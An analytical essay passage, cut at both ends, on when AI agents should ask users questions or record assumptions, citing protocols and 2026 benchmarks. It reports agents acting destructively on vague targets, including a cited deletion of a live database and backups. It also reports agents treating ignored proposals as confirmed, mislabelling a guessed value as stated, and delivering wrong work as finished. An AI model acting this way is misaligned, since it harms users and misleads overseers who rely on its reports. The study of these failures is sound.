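A blank is therefore safer than a wrong figure only if the parties clearly meant to be bound and a court can find a standard for filling it. They can remove most of the doubt by writing the standard into the contract, as the tile companies did with their price index. If the index's publisher stopped producing it before the second year, New York's version of section 2-305 would still entitle the manufacturer to a reasonable price.

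## When agents ask, and when asking is worth the cost

If an AI agent lacks a value that a tool requires, it has to get one before the tool will run, whereas a court can supply a missing price years after the parties signed a contract. The user is the person most likely to have the value, and might reply in a minute, compared with the eight days it took to get a reply to RFI 7. Agents still ask less often than they could, and some of the questions they do ask aren't worth the user's time.

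### An RFI inside a program

The simplest way to let an agent ask questions is to give it a tool that shows the user one and returns the answer as text. Several technical standards now include a more formal version of this tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its *Elicitation* (2026) describes how the program that runs a tool can request information from the user. If the mezzanine agent calls a beam-sizing tool without giving a live load, for example, the program sends back a message and a short form, which the harness shows to the user. Until July 2026, the program sent this request while the call was still open. As MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains, the program now ends the call by returning a list of the information still needed, and the harness repeats the call with the user's answers.

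Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for agents that hand tasks to each other, lets an agent pause a whole task. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines an "input required" state for when the agent needs more input from the user to proceed. This state interrupts the task, unlike failure or cancellation, which end it. Agent Client Protocol's *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announces forms like MCP's for that protocol, a third standard, in which the agent itself sends the question.

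An MCP form has some of the fields of RFI 7, but not all of them:

| RFI 7 | MCP form |
|---|---|
| From and to | The harness must show which program is asking. Whoever is using the harness replies |
| Number and date | No field |
| Reference to a drawing | No field, though the message can mention one |
| Question | A message, plus a form that accepts text, numbers, yes or no, or choices from a list |
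| Proposed answer | An optional default value |
| Reply needed by | No field |
| Effect on cost and time | No field, though the message can mention it |
| Reply | Accept (with the values), decline or cancel |
| Source of the reply | No field, unless the developer adds one |

An A2A task has an ID and a history, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. But an agent asks its question in an ordinary message, so each developer decides whether to include a proposed answer or a deadline.

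The form's typed fields are an improvement on paper because a field that accepts only a number would reject a reply like "coordinate with the general contractor", which the fabricator got in the Memphis hospital case. The form also helps by separating declining from cancelling, so the tool's program can distinguish a user who refuses to answer from one who closes the window by accident. Model Context Protocol requires the program to handle both, and suggests offering alternatives or asking again later. But a badly written program could still default to 125 psf without notifying anyone.

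The default value carries the same risk as the proposed answer in RFI 7. A harness that supports defaults will probably fill them in beforehand, so a user in a hurry can confirm 125 psf with one click. The result looks the same as a figure the user typed in after calling the warehouse owner.

The most serious omission is a check that the person answering has the authority to do so. The form goes to whoever is using the harness, who may be a junior designer who doesn't know what the owner plans to store. A developer can partly fix this by adding a text field such as "Who gave you this figure?" MCP also doesn't require the tool's program to keep a record of the questions, so the harness has to number and store them if anyone is to look them up later.

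However, the tool's program sends a form only when it detects that a value is missing, so it won't send one if the model has already written 125 in the call. The developer could leave a value as important as the floor load out of the fields the model fills in, so that only the user can supply it.

### How often agents ask

Agents don't always ask questions when they have a way to. The broadest test of this is AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues wrote each of its 48 tasks in seven versions. One version has full information, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

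A run was complete if the agent finished the task as originally specified, and successful if it also kept to the original restrictions. With full information, 76.5% of runs were successful. The other six versions went much worse:

| What the instructions lacked | Complete | Successful | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
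| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The 12.5% success rate with a missing goal understates how well agents did, because nobody answered their questions, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to produce therefore failed. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average for the same model and harness on the full version. This raises success with a missing goal to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, presumably because an ambiguous goal still gave them something to do.

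Agents can also stop without asking. In 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness kept to the restrictions but didn't finish the task. In 57 of those 112 runs, it never asked for anything.

Working without asking also takes more computing time. Agents used about 69% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) when the context was ambiguous than when they had full information. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources.

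The striking result in the last row of the table comes from agents judged against restrictions that nobody had told them about. In one scheduling task, the full version forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops that ban and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. American courts would hardly expect a contractor to ask about a gap that well hidden. The row shows that an agent can finish a job while breaking a rule the user forgot to mention, but not that agents ignore rules they are given.

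The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer. In the scheduling task, it still bans the use of clearly secret material, although the t 
descriptions present that material as part of the submission. Agents broke a restriction in more than half of the completed runs, and they rarely asked.

Request rates across the six incomplete versions averaged 8.5%, 9.5% and 10.7% in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw also asked about 6 percentage points more often than agents in the others when nothing was missing, so some of the extra questions were probably unnecessary. NullClaw's effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer who wants an agent to ask more therefore has to test the specific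 combination of model and harness.

### Questions that ignore the damage

A second benchmark covers work where a wrong guess can destroy something. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. For each job, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, varying how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They kept the environment and the correct action the same across all 32.

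The agents acted in roughly half to four-fifths of runs, depending on the model and harness. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary, which amounts to 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one", which could fit several objects.

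Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target suggests an obvious question, which one the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't. That's plausible, but it means agents guess when a question would be most valuable. In one incident the researchers cite, an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups.

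The harness also made a difference. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run and no question. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness has a more prominent tool for asking, but they didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool. Huang and colleagues, who ran Codex non-interactively, found nothing unusual about its request rate. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because within OpenCode DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%.

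### What an answer recovers

AM-Bench's estimate assumes that a question brings back all the missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents get actual replies. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. They gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user, a second language model that had the deleted details and answered only questions about them.

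On tasks that require a variety of tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the complete versions, 47% of the incomplete ones without asking, and 78% of the incomplete ones when it could ask. (A task counted as solved if one of three tries succeeded.) The answers recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost when information was deleted. On a set of office tasks, the five models gained only about 4 to 7 points. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better, but they probably still fail some tasks even after getting an answer.

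Asking more often didn't always bring more benefit. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points. The most common fault was packing several questions into one, which makes it easy for the user to answer only the first. RFI 7 avoids this because it is a request for one number.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than deleted information. A phrase like "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, whereas agents had a chance to notice a complete blank. This fits the higher request rates for missing goals in AM-Bench, and is a good reason for users to write "TBD" when they don't know something instead of wording it vaguely.

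In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy its user was. In one version, the user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions. In another, the user was an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The scores below are the average share of each task the agent completed. When it couldn't ask at all, the average was 39.3%.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Average score |
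|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

So a sentence or two in the instructions can more than double the number of questions. The returns diminish quickly. The executive's 124 questions raised the score by 16.7 points, but going from 186 questions to 266 added only 2.3. Whether the extra 80 were worthwhile depends on how valuable the user's time is and how bad a wrong result would be, and Pu and colleagues didn't estimate either.

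### Pricing a guess and a question

The choice becomes clearer with some numbers. Suppose an engineer has a guess for a missing value. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, and L the loss if people find out late. Recording the guess costs k. It gives a reader of the register a chance r of catching a wrong guess early, when the repair costs only R. Asking costs c, including any delay. The expected costs are:

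- Silent guess: pL
- Recorded guess: k + p[(1 − r)L + rR]
- Question, if the answer is correct: c

In this example, p = 0.3, r = 0.6, R = $3,000, k = $20 and c = $4,080. These numbers are invented, except for $1,080 of c, which is the cost of handling an RFI according to Navigant's informal survey. The other $3,000 of c is the cost of waiting for an answer. L is $40,000 for a serious mistake, such as beams that are too small, and $5,000 for a lesser one.

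| Choice | L = $40,000 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| Recorded guess | $5,360 | $1,160 |
| Question | $4,080 | $4,080 |

The engineer should ask about the beams. For the lesser mistake, asking costs more than three times as much as recording the guess. With these numbers, asking is cheaper than a recorded guess only when L exceeds about $29,300, but it is cheaper than a silent guess once L exceeds $13,600. A working register therefore makes questions unnecessary when L falls between those two amounts.

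Recording a guess costs less than guessing silently in both columns, because recording saves pr(L − R) on average and costs only k. In the second column, spending $20 saves $360. The saving depends on r. If nobody reads the register, r is zero and the engineer has wasted the $20. If readers catch more than about 72% of wrong guesses, recording is cheaper than asking even for the beams.

These figures also depend on the answer being correct. If there is a 5% chance that the reply is wrong and nobody notices until late, the expected cost of asking is $4,080 plus 5% of $40,000, or $6,080, which is more than the cost of the recorded guess. A client who clicks "accept" on a default of 125 psf without checking could easily be wrong more than 5% of the time.

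The engineer can often do better than any of the three by asking and working from a recorded guess until the reply comes. This avoids the $3,000 wait and costs $1,080 for the question, $20 for the record, and an expected $900 for early repairs (a 30% chance of $3,000). The total is $2,000, less than half the cost of asking and waiting. OpenAI's advice on reversible assumptions follows the same logic. The approach works as long as the reply arrives before any step that is hard to reverse, such as pouring concrete or, for an agent, deleting a database. When L is only $5,000, recording the guess without asking is still cheaper.

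This arithmetic also shows where the agents that ignored possible damage went wrong. They asked more when an unclear target raised p, the chance of a wrong guess, but hardly took L into account.

### Choosing which question to send

To make this comparison, an agent must estimate p, and models tend to estimate it too low. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), models stated their confidence at each step, and GPT-5.1 was more confident than its results justified on all five benchmarks. If an agent puts p at 0.05 when it is 0.3, it will estimate the cost of a recorded guess about the beams at $910 instead of $5,360, and it won't ask.

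A single confidence figure also mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure which of many similar shirts to buy, or unsure what colour the user wants, and only the second is a reason to ask. Matsnev therefore had the models separately rate how incomplete the request seemed, from 0 to 1, and ask a question if the rating was 0.5 or more. On household tasks where half the instructions lacked a detail, a score that penalises both missed and needless questions was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. But average success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, because some agents spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they did the task less well.

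In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to choose the questions. The researchers know the user's true goal during training, so they can measure the probability the model assigns to it before and after each exchange. The reward is the increase in log-probability, averaged over the goal's tokens.

In a simplified mezzanine example, suppose the true goal is "250 psf" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The model asks what the platform will hold, is told ceramic tiles, and raises the probability to 0.8. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the model instead asks "Is there anything else I should know?" and the user replies "No", the probability stays at 0.2 and the reward is zero, the same as for not asking. The simulated user in training gives details only when asked specific, relevant questions,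 because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

Across five agents, this method raised success by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. The gain is small, but one comparison suggests that the choice of reward matters, because a question can read well without getting the agent any useful information. In customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, an agent with no help succeeded 15.4% of the time. With an untrained question-chooser, it succeeded 14.9% of the time and asked an average of 4.2 questions per task. After the question-chooser was trained, success rose to 17.8% with 1.3 questions per task. When training instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%.

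However, a reward for information gain measures how much the agent learns and doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. If the owner's full wishes include grey guardrails, a question about their colour can earn a reward just as a question about the floor load can, because both answers raise the probability the agent assigns to the true goal.

Two other approaches take the consequences into account. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent compare the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands from the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. Its lead reached 1.36 points of utility, defined as benefit minus effort, when questions demanded a lot of effort. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision into an optimisation problem, so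 that a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. By that standard, the guardrails' colour is worth nothing if it doesn't affect the design. Few real tasks come with a solver, but an agent could roughly apply the same test, which planners use to rank assumptions, by checking whether any likely answer would change its next step.

### Fifty questions at a minute each

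Asking an agent's user a question rarely costs $4,080. Suppose an answer takes one minute and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, so that c is $1. If p is 0.3, asking is cheaper than a silent guess whenever a mistake would cost more than $3.33. Asking then seems worthwhile for almost every gap, and a long task could easily have fifty gaps.

Suppose three of those fifty gaps could each lead to a $1,000 mistake, for example by sending a confidential report to the wrong client. The other 47 concern details such as file names, where a mistake costs $2. Reading a recorded guess takes six seconds, or 10 cents, and fixing a small mistake early costs 50 cents. With p and r as before, the expected costs are:

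| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Guess all fifty silently | $928 |
| Ask all fifty | $50 |
| Ask the important three and record the other 47 | $23 |

Asking everything is far better than guessing everything, but it takes 50 minutes of someone's time. Under the third policy, the user spends three minutes answering questions and just under five reading the list. That result depends on the agent recognising the three questions that matter. Missing one would cost an expected $300 if nobody caught the mistake early.

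A minute is also too low an estimate for a question that interrupts other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites studies of office work showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. If each answer takes a minute and the user then needs five minutes to get back to work, fifty separate questions take five hours, while the same fifty in one form take 55 minutes. An MCP form can have several fields, so an agent can batch questions this way. But an agent often finds a gap only after it has done some of the work, and if it holds that question for the next batch, it has to wait or guess in the meantime.

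The answers may also get worse. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because people get tired of approving them. By the fortieth form, a user may be accepting whatever default is in the box. If one of the three important questions comes fortieth, the agent's guess is then recorded as the user's decision, which is arguably worse than recording it openly as a guess, because nobody will think to check it.

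Sometimes the fifty questions are the same question repeated across fifty tasks, such as which client code to put on an invoice. The agent could then ask once, store the answer and use it as a legitimate default from then on. Answering would take the user one minute instead of fifty.

Agents are poor at asking for information they will need later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with simulated users who had standing preferences they never volunteered, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agents could ask about preferences while helping with everyday tasks. Later, while the user was offline, they had to make choices that each depended on one of those preferences. All eight models did at least 62 percentage points worse than when they were told the relevant preference. Instructing them to ask about standing preferences closed at most 15.5% of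 that gap.

The benchmark is deliberately hard, because the early tasks don't require the preference and the agent has to foresee that a later task might. An invoice code is easier to handle, since the agent needs it the first time and then only has to keep it. But a stored answer can go out of date, like the load from last year's mezzanine. The agent should store each answer with its date and the kind of case it covers, so that the user can correct it when something changes.

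## Assumption registers kept by agents

An agent that asks its user three questions and guesses 47 other details has to record those guesses where the user can find them. The final message is the simplest place, but people lose it when they copy the result into another document. It also doesn't show which parts of the work depend on each guess. Some developers have therefore given agents a register to fill in as they work. The designs differ mainly in what an entry describes, which can be a step in a calculation, an arrangement with the user, or a single value.

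### Steps that cite their assumptions

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for long calculations in theoretical physics. One language model, the main solver, plans the work and hands computations to others. They all write to a shared ledger, which can gain entries but never lose them. Each entry has a type, such as assumption, computation or final answer, and a status of accepted, rejected or superseded. It also lists the earlier entries it depends on.

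Before deriving anything, the main solver has to record how it reads the problem. If the wording allows two reasonable readings, its choice becomes an assumption entry, and later steps that rely on the choice cite that entry. If the mezzanine agent kept such a ledger, it might look like this after the warehouse owner replied:

| Entry | Type | Content | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
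| 1 | Assumption | The live load is 125 psf. The brief gives none | | Superseded |
| 2 | Computation | Beam sizes for 125 psf | 1 | Superseded |
| 3 | Computation | Position of the stairs | | Accepted |
| 4 | Follow-up | Owner: ceramic tiles, 250 psf | | Accepted |
| 5 | Correction | Replaces entry 1: the live load is 250 psf | 4 | Accepted |
| 6 | Computation | Beam sizes for 250 psf | 5 | Accepted |
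| 7 | Final answer | Layout and beam sizes | 3, 6 | Accepted |

Anyone who doubts the beam sizes can trace the numbers back to the owner's reply. Entries 1 and 2 stay in the ledger, just as a false entry stays in an engineer's register.

An engineer's register lists what depends on each assumption, so the engineer has to foresee everything that will depend on the floor load, for example, or come back later to add it. In Solver Agent, each step names the assumptions it uses, which is less work because the main solver is already working with them. Software can then reverse the links to produce the engineer's list.

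The main solver can select pivotal steps and send them to a verifier, a separate model that receives only the step and the entries it cites, so a step that relies on anything unrecorded should look unsupported. If the verifier rejects a step, the main solver has to write a correction and redo whatever depended on that step. Before the user gets an answer, another verifier reads the whole ledger, working back from the answer to the original problem to check for unrecorded assumptions and superseded entries still in use. Any later change to the solution cancels this second verifier's approval, so the ledger also works as a release gate.

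The ledger has the same weakness as an engineer's register, because an assumption "can only be scrutinized once it has been written down", as Morgensztern and colleagues put it. The verifiers are also language models and may overlook the same unstated choice as the main solver. The physicists used the system to prove a theorem and work through examples in string theory, and they consider it more reliable than an ordinary chat interface. But they didn't compare results with and without the ledger, so their work shows that an agent can keep one but not how much it helps.

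### Proposals the user never accepted

A personal assistant can also wrongly assume that its user has agreed to something. In one test conversation, a user gets an invitation from a friend in a painting class. The assistant offers to accept it, and adds that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Instead of answering, the user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks months later, the assistant should ask the user before replying, because the user never agreed to the standing rule.

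Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found that agents often miss this distinction. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they saved as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In another test, a memory program recorded that a user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", although the assistant had suggested this and the user had changed the subject. All four models that read the note followed it when buying the next audiobook.

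To prevent this, the researchers added a ledger of arrangements and a check before each action that has side effects, such as sending a message or paying a deposit. It works in four steps:

1. After each conversation, a language model updates the ledger. An entry gives the proposal, who made it, where it applies, the words that serve as evidence, and a status. An assistant's proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it. It can also become confirmed, scoped (accepted for certain cases only), revised or rejected.
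2. The agent reads the whole ledger before its ordinary memory, with instructions to trust the ledger if the two conflict.
3. When the agent is about to act, its model picks out the relevant entry and fixed rules decide what happens. A confirmed arrangement lets the action through. A pending or rejected one means the agent has to ask. A scoped one lets the action through only in the cases the user named.
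4. If the action passes, a further check searches the original conversations for the six most relevant exchanges, in case the ledger missed a proposal or a change of mind.

For the mezzanine, the entry "125 psf, proposed by agent, pending" would let the agent lay out the stairs but stop it from ordering steel, much like a hold on a drawing. One important difference is that the action goes ahead if the check itself fails. A developer should probably reverse that default for something as hard to undo as a steel order.

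Chen and colleagues tested the system on 160 scenarios, using pairs of matched histories that differed in how the user had responded to the proposal. An agent scored on a pair only if it acted when the user had accepted the proposal and asked when the user had ignored it, so an agent that always asked scored nothing. Given the complete conversations but no ledger, DeepSeek-Flash got 6% of pairs right and Qwen3.8-Flash got 13%. The ledger and checks raised these figures to 56% and 49%. Unauthorised actions fell from just over half of the relevant cases to about an eighth. Both models still failed on roughly half of the pairs, and the conversations were artificial.

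The checks may account for much of the gain. In one comparison, the researchers removed the ledger but kept the rules and the search of old conversations. DeepSeek-Flash then got 27% of pairs right, compared with 44% with the ledger. Qwen3.8-Flash got 36% without the ledger and 41% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The status field matters because an agent that later rereads its old guesses may treat them as settled. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's past proposals to one memory program, Qwen3.8-Flash acted on ignored proposals in 53% of cases, up from 26%. Adding each proposal's status brought this down to 29%. A list of old guesses without statuses can therefore be worse than no list.

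Deciding when a user has accepted a proposal is also hard. Of 395 proposals an assistant made in a sample of real chats, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. For another 41%, they went along with what the assistant was doing without agreeing to anything. A ledger that required explicit acceptance would leave most of these proposals pending, and the agent would have to ask about each one before relying on it.

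### A source tag for each item

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a more detailed record. Its system, AgenticTO, turns a written brief for a mechanical part into a specification for topology optimisation, a method in which software distributes a limited amount of material to make the part as stiff as possible. The specification has separate items for the units, the material, each support, each load, and each region that must stay solid or empty.

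In some of their tests, the agent had to give every item one of three tags:

- *Stated* means that the brief gives the value.
- *Derived* means that the agent calculated it from numbers in the brief.
- *Assumed* means that the agent chose it because the brief was silent or ambiguous.

For the mezzanine, the span would be tagged "stated", the floor area "derived" and the live load of 125 psf "assumed". The agent doesn't have to notice that the load is missing, because the form requires a source for every item. However, AgenticTO stores the tags in a session record, not in the specification. Someone who opens only the specification sees 125 without the "assumed" tag, as on a drawing that is missing its "(TBR-01)" marker.

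### Fifty briefs

Yang and Wang tested the system on 50 briefs. Forty were complete, and seven lacked something that would change the design. One of the seven describes an arm that carries a camera and "attaches to the robot frame", without specifying where it attaches or which way the camera's weight pulls. The other three briefs were impossible to satisfy, such as one for a bracket on a rail that lets it slide in the direction of the force pushing it.

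OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol attempted every brief under several sets of rules. A result counted as correct if the specification matched a reference version or if the agent refused an impossible brief.

| What the agent did | Right | Wrong but delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the specification without tools | 37 | 1 | None allowed |
| Used tools | 44 | 6 | None allowed |
| Used tools and tagged every item | 42 | 8 | None allowed |
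| Used tools and asked freely | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Used tools, tagged every item, and asked only about "assumed" items | 47 | 3 | 6 |

With tools, the agent produced more right answers but also more hidden errors. Without them, it mostly failed in obvious ways, by producing an invalid file or refusing. When it had tools but couldn't ask questions, its instructions were to choose a reasonable value and say so. Five of the six wrong specifications had a guess in place of a missing fact, and the sixth added solid pads that weren't in the brief, even though the brief was complete.

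All six passed all of the system's automatic checks, such as whether the supports hold the part still. The errors could still be serious. One made the part more than two and a half times as flexible under the intended load, and another left effectively no material to carry that load.

The agent listed its guesses in its closing message in all six cases. But it also mentioned an assumption in the closing message for each of the 41 correct specifications, so the messages didn't help an engineer decide which parts to check.

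When the agent could ask freely, it got everything right but asked 59 questions. Only 14 of them concerned the incomplete briefs. The other 45 concerned 26 of the complete briefs, although Yang and Wang didn't work out how many of those questions the briefs already answered.

In each of the eight wrong specifications in that test, the agent had put "assumed" on an item that was wrong. But it had also put "assumed" on something in 25 of the 39 correct specifications, not counting tags on materials. An engineer who reviewed every specification with such a tag would have to open 33 of the 47 to find the eight errors.

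When the agent could ask only about items it had tagged "assumed", it asked six questions instead of 59, none of them about a complete brief, and got 47 briefs right. In the three it got wrong, it had tagged the wrong item as "assumed" and then not asked about it. Yang and Wang suggest, but haven't tested, a stricter rule that would block the specification until someone had settled every "assumed" item that affects the design. This might bring back many of the needless questions.

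The result of 50 out of 50 is a best case, because a script with access to the reference specification answered the questions and supplied the missing facts even when none of the agent's options was right. A real engineer may not know the answer or may give a wrong one. Yang and Wang also wrote the briefs and judged the disputed results. One of them repeated the original judgments without seeing which set of rules had produced each result, and agreed with the other on 33 of 41. Only one author judged the tests with tags, and he could see which rules applied. The differences between 44 and 42 and between 50 and 47 could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 59 questions to six.

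### Noticing the gap

An agent's assumption register is meant to make its guesses visible. For that to work, the agent has to notice when an input is missing, label the value it supplies truthfully, mark few enough values for the marks to be useful, and link each guess to the work that depends on it.

When agents fail to record an assumption, it is often because they didn't notice that information was missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. From real chats, they identified three kinds of information that people leave out of research questions: the scope, the exact technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They then removed these from questions in three existing benchmarks to create a test called UNDERSPEC-DR.

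One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation from the question, the agent DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score for covering the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The researchers tested three agents on each benchmark. Even when they removed all three kinds of information at once, the share of runs with no sign that the agent had noticed ranged from 48% to 93% across the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and was more than half in eight of them. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in about 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer. Scores fell by 26% to 65%. For the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the text about as well as before, so a reader who checked them wouldn't discover the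 problem.

For the mezzanine's beams, a silent guess had an expected cost of $12,000 and a recorded one $5,360. An agent can record a guess only if it notices that something is missing, and GPT-5.4 recognised about a quarter of the stripped questions on two of the benchmarks. If an agent notices a quarter of its gaps and records every guess it knows about, the average cost is 0.25 × $5,360 + 0.75 × $12,000, or $10,340. Newer models may notice more gaps.

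Compulsory tags reduce this problem, but only for items on the form. A literature report has no fixed list of fields, so nothing prompts the agent to write "type of operation: assumed".

### Why stated assumptions can look harmful

In three of the four kinds of question with information removed, runs lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing missing. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents should leave their assumptions unstated.

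Wen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that agents mostly notice the harder gaps. Suppose that 100 questions have an easy gap that costs 10 points and another 100 have a hard gap that costs 40. Stating an assumption makes no difference to either loss. The agent notices 10 of the easy gaps and 50 of the hard ones, and always states an assumption when it notices. With these invented figures, the averages come out as follows:

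| Runs | Easy gaps | Hard gaps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an assumption | 10 | 50 | 35 points |
| Noticed nothing | 90 | 50 | 21 points |

The runs with stated assumptions look much worse, but stating them may have done no harm. Those runs may have had harder gaps, and the researchers didn't measure how hard each gap was. A better test would give the same agent the same question twice and tell it to state its assumptions in only one run.

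Openly covering several readings can also make an agent's report worse, because it leaves less space for the right one. When the researchers replaced the name of one fungus with "a fungus", DR Tulu divided its report between two kinds of fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that a user who reads it could stop and correct the question. The scoring compares the report with the original question, so a report on the wrong subject scores badly even if its first line states what the agent assumed.

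### Truthful labels

In the tests with tags, every wrong specification from GPT-6.1-Sol had an "assumed" tag on at least one of its wrong items. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced one clearly false label. In a specification with forces in kilonewtons, it entered 210,000 for the stiffness of steel, which is the usual figure when forces are in newtons, and tagged the value "stated". A reviewer who trusts that tag will not check the value.

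Hermes and OpenJarvis did far worse, recording as facts most of the ignored proposals they kept. Timing is one likely reason. In AgenticTO, the agent tags each item while it has the brief, whereas a memory program extracts a short note from a conversation and may drop the user's response. Storing the exact words behind a label, as the ledger of arrangements does, at least lets someone check the label.

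### Marking fewer values

A truthful label can still be useless if nearly everything has one. Yang and Wang's results include several ways to mark doubtful specifications:

| Method | Wrong specifications marked | Correct specifications marked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes mention an assumption | 5 of 6 | 19 of 41 |
| "Assumed" tags by GPT-6.1-Sol | 8 of 8 | 25 of 39 |
| "Assumed" tags by Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 44 |
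| A program looks for each number in the brief | 12 of 32 | 11 of 332 |

The rows come from different sets of runs, so they aren't strictly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 could also ask questions, which left it with fewer errors to mark. The tag counts exclude materials.

The program in the last row used no language model. It checked whether the numbers that position each support, load and solid or empty region, and the size of each force, appeared in the brief or followed from it by simple arithmetic. About half of the specifications it marked were wrong, compared with about a quarter of those with tags from GPT-6.1-Sol. But it missed 20 of the 32 errors, because an agent can take a number from the brief and apply it in the wrong direction. It would make sense to run the program alongside the tags, and an engineer could start with the specifications that both marked.

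Most of the tags on correct specifications weren't necessarily mistakes, either, since a guess can turn out to be right. But some seem avoidable. GPT-6.1-Sol often put "assumed" on a stiffness it had looked up for an alloy named in the brief. Counting those tags raises the number of correct specifications with a tag from 25 to 38 out of 39. A separate tag for handbook values would keep them off the list of guesses and still show their source.

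The remaining entries need ranking, as in any long register. AgenticTO's solver could help by recalculating the part with another plausible value for each "assumed" item. In companion work, Yang and Wang use a similar idea to choose which questions to ask.

### Tracing what depends on a guess

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) meas
how an early mistake can spread a long way through the work of coding agents. The "assumptions" in the title are pieces of code that an agent wrongly believed to be correct, and none of the agents kept a register. In a building design, a wrong floor load spreads in much the same way, from the beams to the footings.

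In one study, agents worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests, built from the histories of 140 real projects. An agent got each request in a new conversation and worked on the code left from the previous requests. Hidden tests checked the work each time, but the agent never learned the results. Averaged over ten models, the final code passed every test in 51% of chains.

An agent was less likely to complete a request correctly when more of the earlier ones were still broken:

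| Earlier requests still failing | GPT-6 Astra succeeds | Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| One | 89.4% | 93.6% |
| Two | 78.3% | 91.9% |
| Three or more | 69.1% | 78.1% |

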